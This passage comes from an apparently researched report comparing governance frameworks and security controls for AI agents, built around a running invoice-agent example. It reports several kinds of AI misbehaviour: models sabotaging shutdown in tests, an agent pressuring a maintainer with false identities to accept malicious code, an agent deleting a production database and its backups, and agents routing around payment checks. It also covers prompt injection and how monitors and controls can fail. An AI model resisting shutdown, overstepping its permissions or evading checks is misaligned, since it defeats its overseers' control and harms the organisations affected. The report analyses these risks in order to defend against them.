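The first five groups resemble risks in NIST's 2024 list, such as harmful bias, data privacy, information integrity and human-AI configuration, and the Berkeley profile mostly explains how agents make them worse. Loss of control has no counterpart among the twelve risks on NIST's list, partly because NIST left out risks it considered speculative. Most of the profile could therefore have been an update to the existing list, and the case for a wholly new category rests largely on loss of control.

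The team also make the good point that an agent's risk can be greater than the sum of the risks from its separate abilities, and that an agent that is safe alone can contribute to harm when it works with others. They therefore want testers to study groups of agents as well as single ones. They suggest comparing a group's results with those of individual agents that each do part of the same task, and with human performance where figures exist. They also want testers to simulate partial failures, tight deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. A test of the invoice agent might take the supplier database offline at month-end to see whether the agent waits or takes the bank details from a web page.

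The profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Systems at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. Under Map 3.5, the profile recommends checkpoints for human review. As Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) explains, a checkpoint could come after a set time unsupervised, after a set number of calls to outside software, or when an agent asks for something outside its defined scope. For example, the company could make the invoice agent stop for review after every 200 payments, or whenever it tries to create a second helper.

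Human reviewers could not check everything a busy agent does, so automated monitors, including other AI systems, watch routine actions. People review unusual or high-stakes actions, and a senior committee handles the most critical ones. An organisation can also partly shut down an agent by withdrawing some of its permissions, and should investigate what went wrong before restoring them.

The most distinctive recommendation is to treat a sufficiently capable agent as untrusted, particularly when its reasoning is hard to inspect. The organisation assumes that the agent might try to work around its controls, though not necessarily that it is malicious, and builds external limits that hold even if it tries. These limits include close monitoring, containment and a sandbox, which is a closed environment where a program cannot affect other systems.

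The Berkeley team support this with tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That result comes from one experimental set-up and does not estimate how often the invoice agent would refuse to stop, but it does show that a company cannot assume an agent will stop just because it has been told to. The external limits would be worth having even for an agent that never resists shutdown, because they also contain the damage from mistakes and prompt injection.

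The team acknowledge that many techniques for measuring risk remain underdeveloped, especially for deception and for behaviour that emerges between agents. They expect managing agents to take more resources than managing general-purpose AI, and they warn that competition may lead companies to spend less on it. They also recognise that comprehensive logs can become a form of continuous surveillance, so they recommend recording only what is needed for safety, security and accountability, encrypting it, and limiting how long it is kept.

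The profile also concedes that existing frameworks are "largely applicable" to agents, though they may be insufficient for tool access and for coordination between agents. This puts it closer to the first view than its long list of dangers suggests.

Stanford Law School's article calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive published framework for agents. This praise has some credibility because its author promotes a rival set of 48 controls and thinks the profile's controls act too late to stop a fast agent.

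### What an autonomy level measures

Both profiles sort agents by autonomy, but there is no agreed scale. The Cloud Security Alliance has published two. Its draft has four tiers, while its *Levels of Autonomy* proposes six levels, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 0, the AI system only gives information and people carry out every action.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a scale with five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The top level, observer, uses the same word as Berkeley's L5. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a company could lower the invoice agent's level by making a clerk approve every payment, without changing the model.

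An agent can also have more than one level on this scale. For a $4,200 bill, the clerk is at most an observer, because the agent pays without asking, but for a $6,000 bill the clerk is an approver. A cautious company would classify the agent by its highest level, while a company that wanted less paperwork would choose the lowest and could defend the choice. A framework that assigned levels to actions would avoid this problem but take more work.

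Osmond and Jego object to autonomy levels altogether. They say a chatbot becomes an agent through a change of structure, when a programmer puts the model in a loop and connects it to tools. In their view, describing this as just a higher degree of autonomy hides the decision that created the risk. They also warn that if special rules begin only at level 4 or 5, they won't cover a level 3 agent that plans and acts through tools.

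That warning applies to any profile that reserves its strongest duties for the top levels, as Berkeley's does. An L3 agent with access to a bank account can lose as much money as an L5 agent. Levels are still useful, though, because agents differ in degree. For example, one might need a clerk's approval for payments above $5,000, and another only for payments above $50,000. A company could first ask whether a system can act through tools at all, and assign levels only to systems that can.

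### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government published guidance for agents before either profile appeared. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's own statement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents. The framework builds on Singapore's 2020 general AI framework. IMDA issued an update on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

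Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable end users to take responsibility. For the invoice agent, the company might set the payment limit before the agent starts work, name a manager who is accountable for the agent, test and monitor it, and teach the clerks when to question it.

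The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even when they obtain those agents from another firm.

| | Cloud Security Alliance | UC Berkeley | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Industry body | University research centre | Government agency |
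| Date | March 2026 | February 2026 | January 2026, updated in May |
| Starting point | Gaps in NIST's two documents | A catalogue of harms, arranged under the AI RMF | Singapore's own earlier frameworks |
| Sorting of agents | Four tiers | Six levels, L0 to L5 | No equivalent scale among its four parts |
| Distinctive feature | Reassessment on a schedule set by tier | Capable agents treated as untrusted | Duties for end users as well as organisations |
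| Main drawback | Draft status and wrong NIST mappings | Heavy demands on money and expertise | No direct link to the AI RMF |

A small American company would probably get the most immediate use from the Alliance's tiers, as long as it looked up the NIST references itself. Berkeley's profile suits an organisation with a security team and agents that could do serious damage. Singapore's four parts are the easiest to explain to a board.

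All three documents call for limits on what an agent can do and a person who answers for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came from an international scientific meeting, has a similar core. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Several match Berkeley's advice: least privilege, human oversight, a traceable identity, and the ability to audit or interrupt an agent's actions. Others cover resistance to attack and stability when several agents work together. Workable tools already exist for some of the principles, but the principles for multi-agent systems are still a subject of research. Most of the ten describe properties an agent should have, so an organisation could adopt them as controls without adding a new risk category.

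### How thinly older frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared Eticas's list of AI risks with 18 outside frameworks. One of the list's eight public categories, Agentic AI, covers autonomous action, tool use and interaction between agents. Eticas's auditors reviewed each category by hand. They recorded strong coverage if at least one risk in the category closely or exactly matched an item in the framework, weak coverage if the best match was only broader, narrower or loosely related, and no coverage if nothing matched.

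They found strong coverage of Agentic AI in five frameworks, weak coverage in two and none in the other eleven. The two with weak coverage were the AI RMF and the European Union's AI Act. The Generative AI Profile and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, had none. By comparison, security and misuse had strong coverage in eleven frameworks.

Five frameworks covered agents well, compared with four for environmental impact, but the type of framework is more informative than the number. Three of the five were made specifically for agents: the Alliance's draft, the AIUC-1 standard and a list of ten leading risks from the security organisation OWASP. The fourth is an IBM catalogue with a section on agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly, but their table also shows a close match with the fifth, AIR 2024, a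 list of risks from regulations and company policies.

The method is limited because Eticas's auditors judged other frameworks against Eticas's own definitions, and they call the mappings tentative. Eticas made Agentic AI an established category only after it had built up mappings to outside frameworks, so its close fit with the purpose-built ones is partly to be expected. The comparison is also generous in counting the Alliance's draft as a reference framework in the same tier as the AI RMF.

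The Generative AI Profile's blank in the Agentic AI row partly reflects how Eticas classifies risks. Eticas puts several agent problems, including tool misuse and the poisoning of an agent's memory, under security, where NIST's profile scores well. The profile's description of indirect prompt injection therefore doesn't count towards the Agentic AI row. That row covers autonomous action and cooperation between agents, and the blank there is consistent with NIST's text, which contains little about tools that act and least of all about delegation.

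### From a category to a test

Even a good risk category is of little use until someone can test for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 lists of AI risks and complain that almost all of them do no more than list the risks. They show how to measure and score one risk, the leaking of personal data, using published benchmark results on how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses placed in its context. The model never revealed them when simply asked, but did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of such a disclosure and 84% of the time after seeing three. On Eticas's scale, these results received severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the worst score gave the model the lowest grade, E.

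The average across the three conditions, 45%, would have hidden both the safe result and the very bad one. A category for tool use would need similar work. Someone would have to decide how to test whether an agent can be led to misuse a payment tool, how many times to run the test, and what failure rate is too high. Eticas has run its full process on privacy and bias risks, but not yet on Agentic AI risks.

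Specialists see some value in a risk-management framework for agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects in AI security. Such a framework came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. Another project for agents, a system of detailed permissions for what an agent may do, came third for importance. Some of the paper's writers disclose a commercial interest in these results, including one who co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. Independent reviewers checked the paper with that in mind.

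## The case for treating agents as a security and identity problem

Companies have long controlled which people and programs can use their systems, and supporters of the third view think agents mostly need the same controls. A company would give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, log its actions, and plan for when something goes wrong. A security team could start with its existing staff and software, without waiting for NIST to revise the AI RMF.

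### Old mistakes in identity management

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies rushing to deploy agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades. One is password sharing. Giving an invoice agent the finance manager's login is the quickest way to get it working, but then neither the bank nor an investigator can tell whether the agent or the manager made a payment. Fisher and Galluzzo want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

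Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that let one program use another. A key works for anyone who has it, gives broad access to the service, and often sits unprotected in a configuration file or log. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow only what the task requires. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, it will work on average for another 45 days if the company replaces it every 90 days, or for seven and a half minutes if it expires after 15 minutes.

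Broad access is riskier for an agent than for an employee, because an agent can try many routes to a goal very quickly. It may also find a forgotten password elsewhere in the company's systems and use it to gain more access. The company therefore has to narrow the invoice agent's own permissions and also find and cancel old credentials that nobody meant the agent to have.

Fisher and Galluzzo are wary of relying on a person to approve an agent's requests. Attackers have defeated login approvals by sending so many requests that the victim accepts one to make them stop, and an agent that asks too often can wear down its approver in the same way. If a clerk approves 200 payments a day without reading them, the company has a record of human approval even though nobody has checked the payments.

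Many of the technical standards already exist. OAuth 2.0, for example, can give an application limited access to an account without the account's password, so the invoice agent could read the company's mail but not send any. Consumer agents are harder to manage because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the two share a login.

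### Guidance from six security agencies

Agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand took a similar position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The American agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which released the guidance on 30 April, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). According to the law-firm summary in Mondaq, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance contains more than 100 recommendations.

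The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems run on the same hardware, software and networks as other IT. They sort the risks into five categories.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts |
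| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates its agents poorly | A support agent that relies on old permissions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or obeys a malicious request | An update agent that deletes firewall logs because an insider asked it to "clean up" |
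| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents that keep handing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused a result | Several agents that together approve a wrong payment |

The procurement example closely resembles the invoice agent example. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them.

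The agencies recommend that an organisation keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent that is not on it. It should check permission at every request, because a decision made at start-up may later be out of date. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any authority they pass on should have an expiry time and a record. People should decide which actions need approval, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

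The third view is therefore closer to the second than it first appears. ASD and its partners tell organisations not to treat AI security as a separate discipline, yet they wrote five categories of risk for agents. They disagree with supporters of agentic profiles mainly over whether the categories belong in a cybersecurity framework or in the AI RMF.

Their advice that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is much stricter than anything in NIST's framework. Taken literally, it would probably rule out an agent that can pay bills from a company's bank account. It also fits poorly with the rest of the guidance, since an organisation that followed it would have little use for the recommendations on high-stakes actions.

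### NIST's programme for agents

Much of NIST's own work on agents in 2026 treats them as a security problem. On 17 February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative's three pillars are helping industry develop standards and supporting American leadership in international standards bodies; encouraging open-source protocols that let agents work with each other and with other systems; and advancing research on agent security and identity.

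The initiative's main purpose is to get agents adopted. NIST worries that companies will hold back if they do not trust agents or cannot connect them to one another. The announcement does not mention the AI RMF or an agent interoperability profile, which some people expected from NIST in late 2026. NIST promises further guidelines but gives no dates.

Another project would adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI. An overlay selects and adjusts the controls that matter for one kind of system, so an overlay for agents would save the imaginary company from working through the whole catalogue. In January, NIST (2026) listed these Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) among its work on AI security. A company that wants to use an agent overlay or the interoperability profile can check its current status on NIST's website.

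The work on identity has produced more detail. It began in February with a concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. The project will end with a practice guide containing example systems NIST has built from commercial products. Such a guide would help a small company more than another list of principles, because its staff could copy a working design.

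### The ten identity tenets

NIST drew on those responses for ten design tenets, which *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets' requirements, which the table matches to tool-use creep, behavioural drift and delegation chains.

| Requirement | Risk it mainly addresses | Effect on the invoice agent |
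|---|---|---|
| An identity separate from the people and systems the agent works for | Delegation chains | Payment records name the agent, not the finance manager |
| A link back to whoever launched the agent | Delegation chains | An investigator can find out who started a helper |
| Minimal access | Tool-use creep | The agent can pay suppliers but not edit their records |
| Temporary access | Tool-use creep | Permission to use the browser ends after month-end |
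| Revocable access | Tool-use creep and delegation chains | The company can withdraw payment rights from the agent or a helper |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | Tool-use creep, and some cases of drift | A clerk approves unusually large payments |
| Permissions kept separate from the agent's own decisions | Tool-use creep | Hidden text in an invoice cannot raise the payment limit |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Delegation chains, and detection of drift | The log shows where the agent found each supplier's bank details |

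The tenets work best in combination. For instance, a company needs least privilege, controls on delegation, permissions separate from the agent's reasoning, and access decisions that follow fixed rules to stop a confused deputy attack. NIST says "guardrails alone are insufficient", so a company should not rely on filters and instructions alone to keep an agent within its limits.

The tenets help least with behavioural drift. The invoice agent could start taking bank details from web pages with no change in its identity, access or owner. The log would contain the evidence, but someone would have to compare it with the agent's behaviour in testing. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology cannot fully meet every tenet, which weakens the claim that companies can manage agents with the tools they already have.

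### When the agent causes the incident

The ten incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October go beyond conventional security. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, as National Law Review explains, but an SI control incident originates with the operator's own agent acting without instructions. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the invoice agent tried to exceed its payment limit on its own initiative and the bank refused, that could be a near-miss.

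The agencies group the practices into five phases:

1. **Prepare:** Limit the agent's access and network connections, build a quick way to stop it, and assume it will often find mistakes in the set-up. Senior leaders should accept the risk before work starts.
2. **Detect:** Define the agent's boundaries, monitor its reasoning and actions, and keep it away from the logs. An organisation can also plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them.
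3. **Respond:** Preserve the evidence, including actions that the system refused. Shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agent obtained.
4. **Recover:** Rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. **Report:** Tell affected parties, meet legal reporting duties, and share lessons with the government and the public where appropriate.

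The definition excludes actions by deliberately sabotaged models and actions that result from prompt injection. This helps researchers measure how often agents exceed their instructions without an attacker's help, but it is less useful to someone handling an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports on an article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, which argues that responders often cannot know at first why an agent acted. They have its identity, its permissions and a record of what it did. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in putting identity first, but it is right about the order of work, because the imaginary company would have to stop the payments before anyone knew whether an invoice contained hidden text.

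There is no good estimate of how common control incidents are. The same article cites one laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes July tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often an agent in an accounts department would cause an incident.

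### Outsiders harmed by someone else's agent

The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out agents that are not yet in public use and have reduced safeguards, which are very different from the invoice agent.

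The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, objects to this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and the executive's own count is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, such as Australia's Medicare portal. None of these outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

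Outsiders may also find out too late to investigate. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so one that heard on day 84 would have six days to save the earliest evidence, and one that heard after four months might have none left.

The critic also notes that the practices leave identity out of the layers to monitor, which are the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network. Yet a deployed agent acts through tokens and permissions, and the systems that receive its requests keep records that the agent did not write. If an agent obtains access to another company's system, the laboratory can cancel only the credentials it controls, so the other company has to cancel the rest.

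Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading businesses that they need more protection, but an outside company does need its own way to detect and stop an unfamiliar agent. The practices offer little help with that, although they do tell laboratories to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. ExecutiveGov reports that possible later phases of NIST's work also concern training and evaluation, so they may not help much either.

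### Limits of existing monitoring and response

IR 8621, NIST's report on its May workshop, contains evidence for the third view and some against it. Participants worried about agents' credentials, as supporters of the view would expect, but warned that identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov. A login record can show that the invoice agent used its own credential to make a payment, but not that the agent had just read a fraudster's web page.

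Containing an agent is also different from containing an infected laptop, which a security team can disconnect from the network. An agent may have access to several online services at once, so isolating one computer may not stop it. Participants discussed withdrawing its credentials and permissions instead. An agent may also act differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, which makes the original records more valuable.

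Those records can be very large. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust's research found that coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or roughly ten commands per request. A log of only what people asked for would therefore leave out most of what happened. Full logs may also contain sensitive information, and MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between protecting it and keeping evidence. The model's vendor may hold some of the evidence, so the imaginary company would need a contractual right to access it after an incident.

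NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk. NIST has set no deadlines. Part B would matter here because a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision. NIST is also considering changes to its guidance on logs. Its March report on monitoring after deployment recorded repeated calls for more guidance (NIST, 2026).

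The draft attack taxonomy from November helps with a narrower problem, the lack of common terms. NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft adds a separate index for attacks on agents, so a company, its vendor and an auditor could refer to the same entry when discussing the same attack. It also describes mitigations, and NIST intends its categories and terms to inform later standards and practice guides. Because the taxonomy is built around attackers, it has no obvious place for an agent that misunderstands an honest request.

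### When access is legitimate but the action is wrong

Many harmful actions by agents involve no attacker, but security controls can still prevent some of them. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's main database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. Nobody had hacked the agent, but narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and backups it could not reach would have preserved the data.

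A case from an Australian gym is less clear-cut. ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The agent achieved what its user wanted, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved. Better access controls at the gym might have blocked the changes, but the user's instructions still left out a limit most people would have taken for granted.

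Access controls help least when every step is within the agent's permissions. Suppose the paper supplier sends the invoice agent a genuine month-end statement listing 30 invoices, averaging $1,200 each, that the agent has already paid. The agent misreads the statement as a new request and pays the full $36,000 again. It uses its own identity and an approved tool, the supplier is real, no payment exceeds $5,000, and the log is complete. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after about 16 payments, but could also hold up legitimate bills on a busy day. A rule against paying an invoice twice would work better, but only if someone had anticipated this mistake.

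A reader of NIST's August post made the same objection in a comment: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The reader is right about what permissions can do but understates the value of limiting an agent's reach. If the invoice agent can lose at most $20,000 in a day, the company can survive many misreadings while it works out how to prevent them.

In their spring guidance, ASD and its five partner agencies recognise misinterpretation of human intent as a common risk. They recommend comparing an agent's current goals with the approved ones, increasing its independence gradually and favouring reversible actions. These recommendations require an organisation to judge behaviour as well as access. The agencies concede that many methods for evaluating agents are still developing and only partly reflect real use, so this advice rests on much less experience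 than their advice on passwords and permissions.

It is not yet clear how much of the harm will come from authorised agents. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicts at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will result from internal policy violations rather than malicious attacks. This forecast covers employees who share too much information or use AI improperly as well as agents that behave badly, so it could be accurate even if agents seldom misread their tasks.

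A company with limited time should still start by limiting its agent's permissions, because narrow access reduces losses from mistakes as well as attacks. It would then need to test separately how often the agent misunderstands its tasks, since the access record can look normal even when it does.

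## The case that written rules need automatic enforcement

An invoice agent can pay dozens of bills in the time a clerk takes to read one. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that risk categories, registers of agents and quarterly reviews will change little unless software checks each action before it happens.

Ordinary access control determines whether an agent may use a payment tool. A runtime check, also called a guardrail, goes further by examining each payment, including its amount, its recipient and what the agent did just before. It then allows the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

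Koch (2026) explains in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that NIST's and ISO's documents set out management duties but contain no rules that a program could run. An organisation can therefore satisfy a framework and still have no effective check on what its agent does.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in financial services. A firm launches an agent as a cautious pilot, then relaxes its confirmation requirements a little at a time. Eventually the agent has as much power as a high-risk system, but the firm still manages it as a pilot, and nobody can say who decided on the change.

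### The Stanford critique of the Berkeley profile

In March 2026, Stanford Law School published an article that applies this argument to UC Berkeley's agentic profile. Its author accepts Berkeley's account of the dangers but thinks the proposed controls suit an agent that acts and then waits. The author offers a rival catalogue of 48 controls. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* describes this catalogue as one of 13 tables in a larger framework, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles. The article reports no tests of any of the 48 controls.

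One criticism is that Berkeley's approval checkpoints come too late. If the invoice agent stops for review after every 200 payments and the twelfth goes to a fraudster, the money is gone long before the review. The author would require approval before each sensitive action instead. The criticism is fair for checkpoints that depend on elapsed time or a count of calls. But it omits two of the profile's other instructions to organisations, as reported by PPC Land: to validate an agent's plans before it carries them out, and to require human approval for any external communication.

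The charge about shutdown is stronger. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," the author writes. If the company stops the invoice agent, helpers it has created may keep paying bills with access keys they already hold. PPC Land's detailed account of the profile covers partial and complete shutdown, automatic triggers, a manual fallback and safeguards against agents that evade shutdown, but it mentions no step for finding and stopping helpers. The rival catalogue includes controls for isolating a stopped agent, reversing its changes and containing messages between agents.

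The author also complains that Berkeley does not explain how a shutdown mechanism would stop an agent that tries to work around it. This is a reasonable question, since some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Berkeley proposes containing the agent from outside, and the catalogue's own "Agent Kill Switch" would need the same protection.

The last charge, that Berkeley fixes permissions in advance although agents acquire tools and delegate tasks as they run, is only partly right. PPC Land reports that the profile calls for automatic shutdown when an agent accesses systems outside its authorised scope, and for withdrawing particular permissions when something triggers an alarm. The author's remedy, a "Safe-Action Filter", blocks any action not on an approved list, which somebody also has to write in advance. Companies often want a fixed limit. For example, the invoice agent's payment limit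 should not rise just because it receives a larger invoice.

### How a policy sentence becomes a program

Suppose the company's policy says that a clerk must approve any payment above $5,000. Koch's method breaks such a sentence into seven parts:

| Part | The payment rule |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The invoice agent, or any helper it creates |
| Action | Send a payment |
| What the rule protects | The company's bank account |
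| Condition | The amount exceeds $5,000 and no clerk has approved this invoice |
| Decision | Hold the payment and ask a clerk |
| Record | The request, the amount, the approver and the time |
| Owner of the rule | The finance manager |

The check is a small program that runs between the agent's scaffolding and the payment tool. When the model requests a $6,200 payment to a supplier, the program reads the amount, looks for an approval in a database that the agent cannot alter, finds none and holds the payment. It records the decision and returns a message that the payment needs approval. Once a clerk has approved that invoice for that amount, the same request goes through. The model's reasoning does not affect the result, so hidden text in an invoice cannot raise the limit.

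The agent could get around the rule by splitting the $6,200 into two payments of $3,100, even without intending to deceive anyone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. To prevent this, the program would have to keep a record of earlier payments and add them up. Koch points out more generally that a sequence of an agent's steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks harmless.

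Other policies are harder to translate:

| Policy | What a program can test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | The supplier's identity, against a list | A fraudster who is already on the list |
| Never pay an invoice twice | The supplier and invoice number, against past payments | A duplicate with a new number |
| Question anything suspicious | A few known signs, such as changed bank details | Signs that nobody listed |
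| Act in the company's interest | Nothing directly | Almost everything |

Koch considers a rule suitable for automatic enforcement when a program has access to the relevant facts beforehand, the wording leaves little to judgement and a mistake would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, Koch rates a list of approved vendors and a €5,000 approval threshold as highly enforceable. Koch gives a low rating to a requirement to rank suppliers fairly and leaves it to careful design, audits and human review.

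A programmer could replace "act in the company's interest" with a testable rule, such as "take every discount for early payment". The agent would then pay early even in a month when the company was short of cash. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule like this one. Koch proposes the method but has not tested it on a working agent.

### Two designs for enforcement software

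*AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform organised around the AI RMF's four functions. Its central part is a single gateway for every action that reaches the outside world. An agent puts its request in a queue. The gateway checks the request against approved lists and rate limits, carries it out if it passes, and logs the request and the result. The network blocks every other way out, so an agent could not skip the check by contacting the bank directly.

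A second agent re-examines what high-risk agents plan to do. If it raises a critical alert, a controller cuts off the suspect agent's network access. The single gateway gives a company one place to apply its rules and one complete record, but all payments stop if it fails.

Huang and colleagues have released an open-source prototype. They report no measurements of how many harmful actions it stops or how often it blocks good ones, and no timing results for the "millisecond kill-switch" in their design. The riskiest step may be using a language model to translate regulations and company policies into code, because a mistake there would affect every later decision. The design does make security staff responsible for signing the rules, which helps if they read them closely.

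Joshi and colleagues address a limit of common policy software, which can check only whether an action is allowed, while real policies also require things to happen afterwards. They use deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty, to write four kinds of rule in machine-readable form: permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that waive an obligation. A company could prohibit its invoice agent from making large payments, permit them with the treasurer's approval, and oblige the agent to report each one to the finance manager.

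One of their examples also deals with creeping authority. The threshold for a large payment is part of the policy, so raising it from $5,000 to $50,000 means changing the policy. Someone must authorise that change, and an auditor can later find it. In an ordinary system, a programmer might change the same number in a settings file without telling anyone.

AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, intercepts an agent's action, looks up the rules that apply and returns a decision. Each decision took under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, a delay nobody would notice in a payment. Joshi and colleagues did not measure the prototype's effect on an agent's mistakes. It only simulates the check that an approval is genuine, and work to connect it to commercial agent platforms is still under way. It can register a duty and raise an alarm when the deadline passes, but it cannot make the agent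 carry out the duty.

### What enforcement has achieved in tests

Better evidence comes from a simulated airline help desk, where an agent can change bookings but must follow a written policy. The booking tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a small model's failures left the database wrong without producing an error message.

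They then added four short programs that checked each proposed change against the policy and the current booking. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain. A more capable model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test. Both models are well behind the best ones now available, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes.

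One of the four checks, on whether a customer was entitled to cancel, produced almost all of the improvement, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. Another was right only 5% of the time, but a company that installed all four and looked only at the overall result would not have noticed.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from the same family of tests. Without safeguards, agents made changes that the policy forbade in 11.1% of customer conversations. Three kinds of safeguard produced no statistically significant reduction in that rate. Im traced some of the failures and found a likely cause. The safeguards worked from a summary that left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests. Reddy and colleagues' programs read the booking database itself, which may explain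 much of the difference.

Im's study also shows that reviewing conversations afterwards can miss forbidden changes. An AI model that graded the transcripts passed at least 10 of the 11 episodes in which people had confirmed such a change, probably because the conversations ended smoothly. A simple rule caught all 11, but it used the test's answer key to determine whether each task called for a change, and no company would have such a key.

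### How well people check an agent's requests

The alternative to automatic enforcement is to have a person approve each action. The most data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

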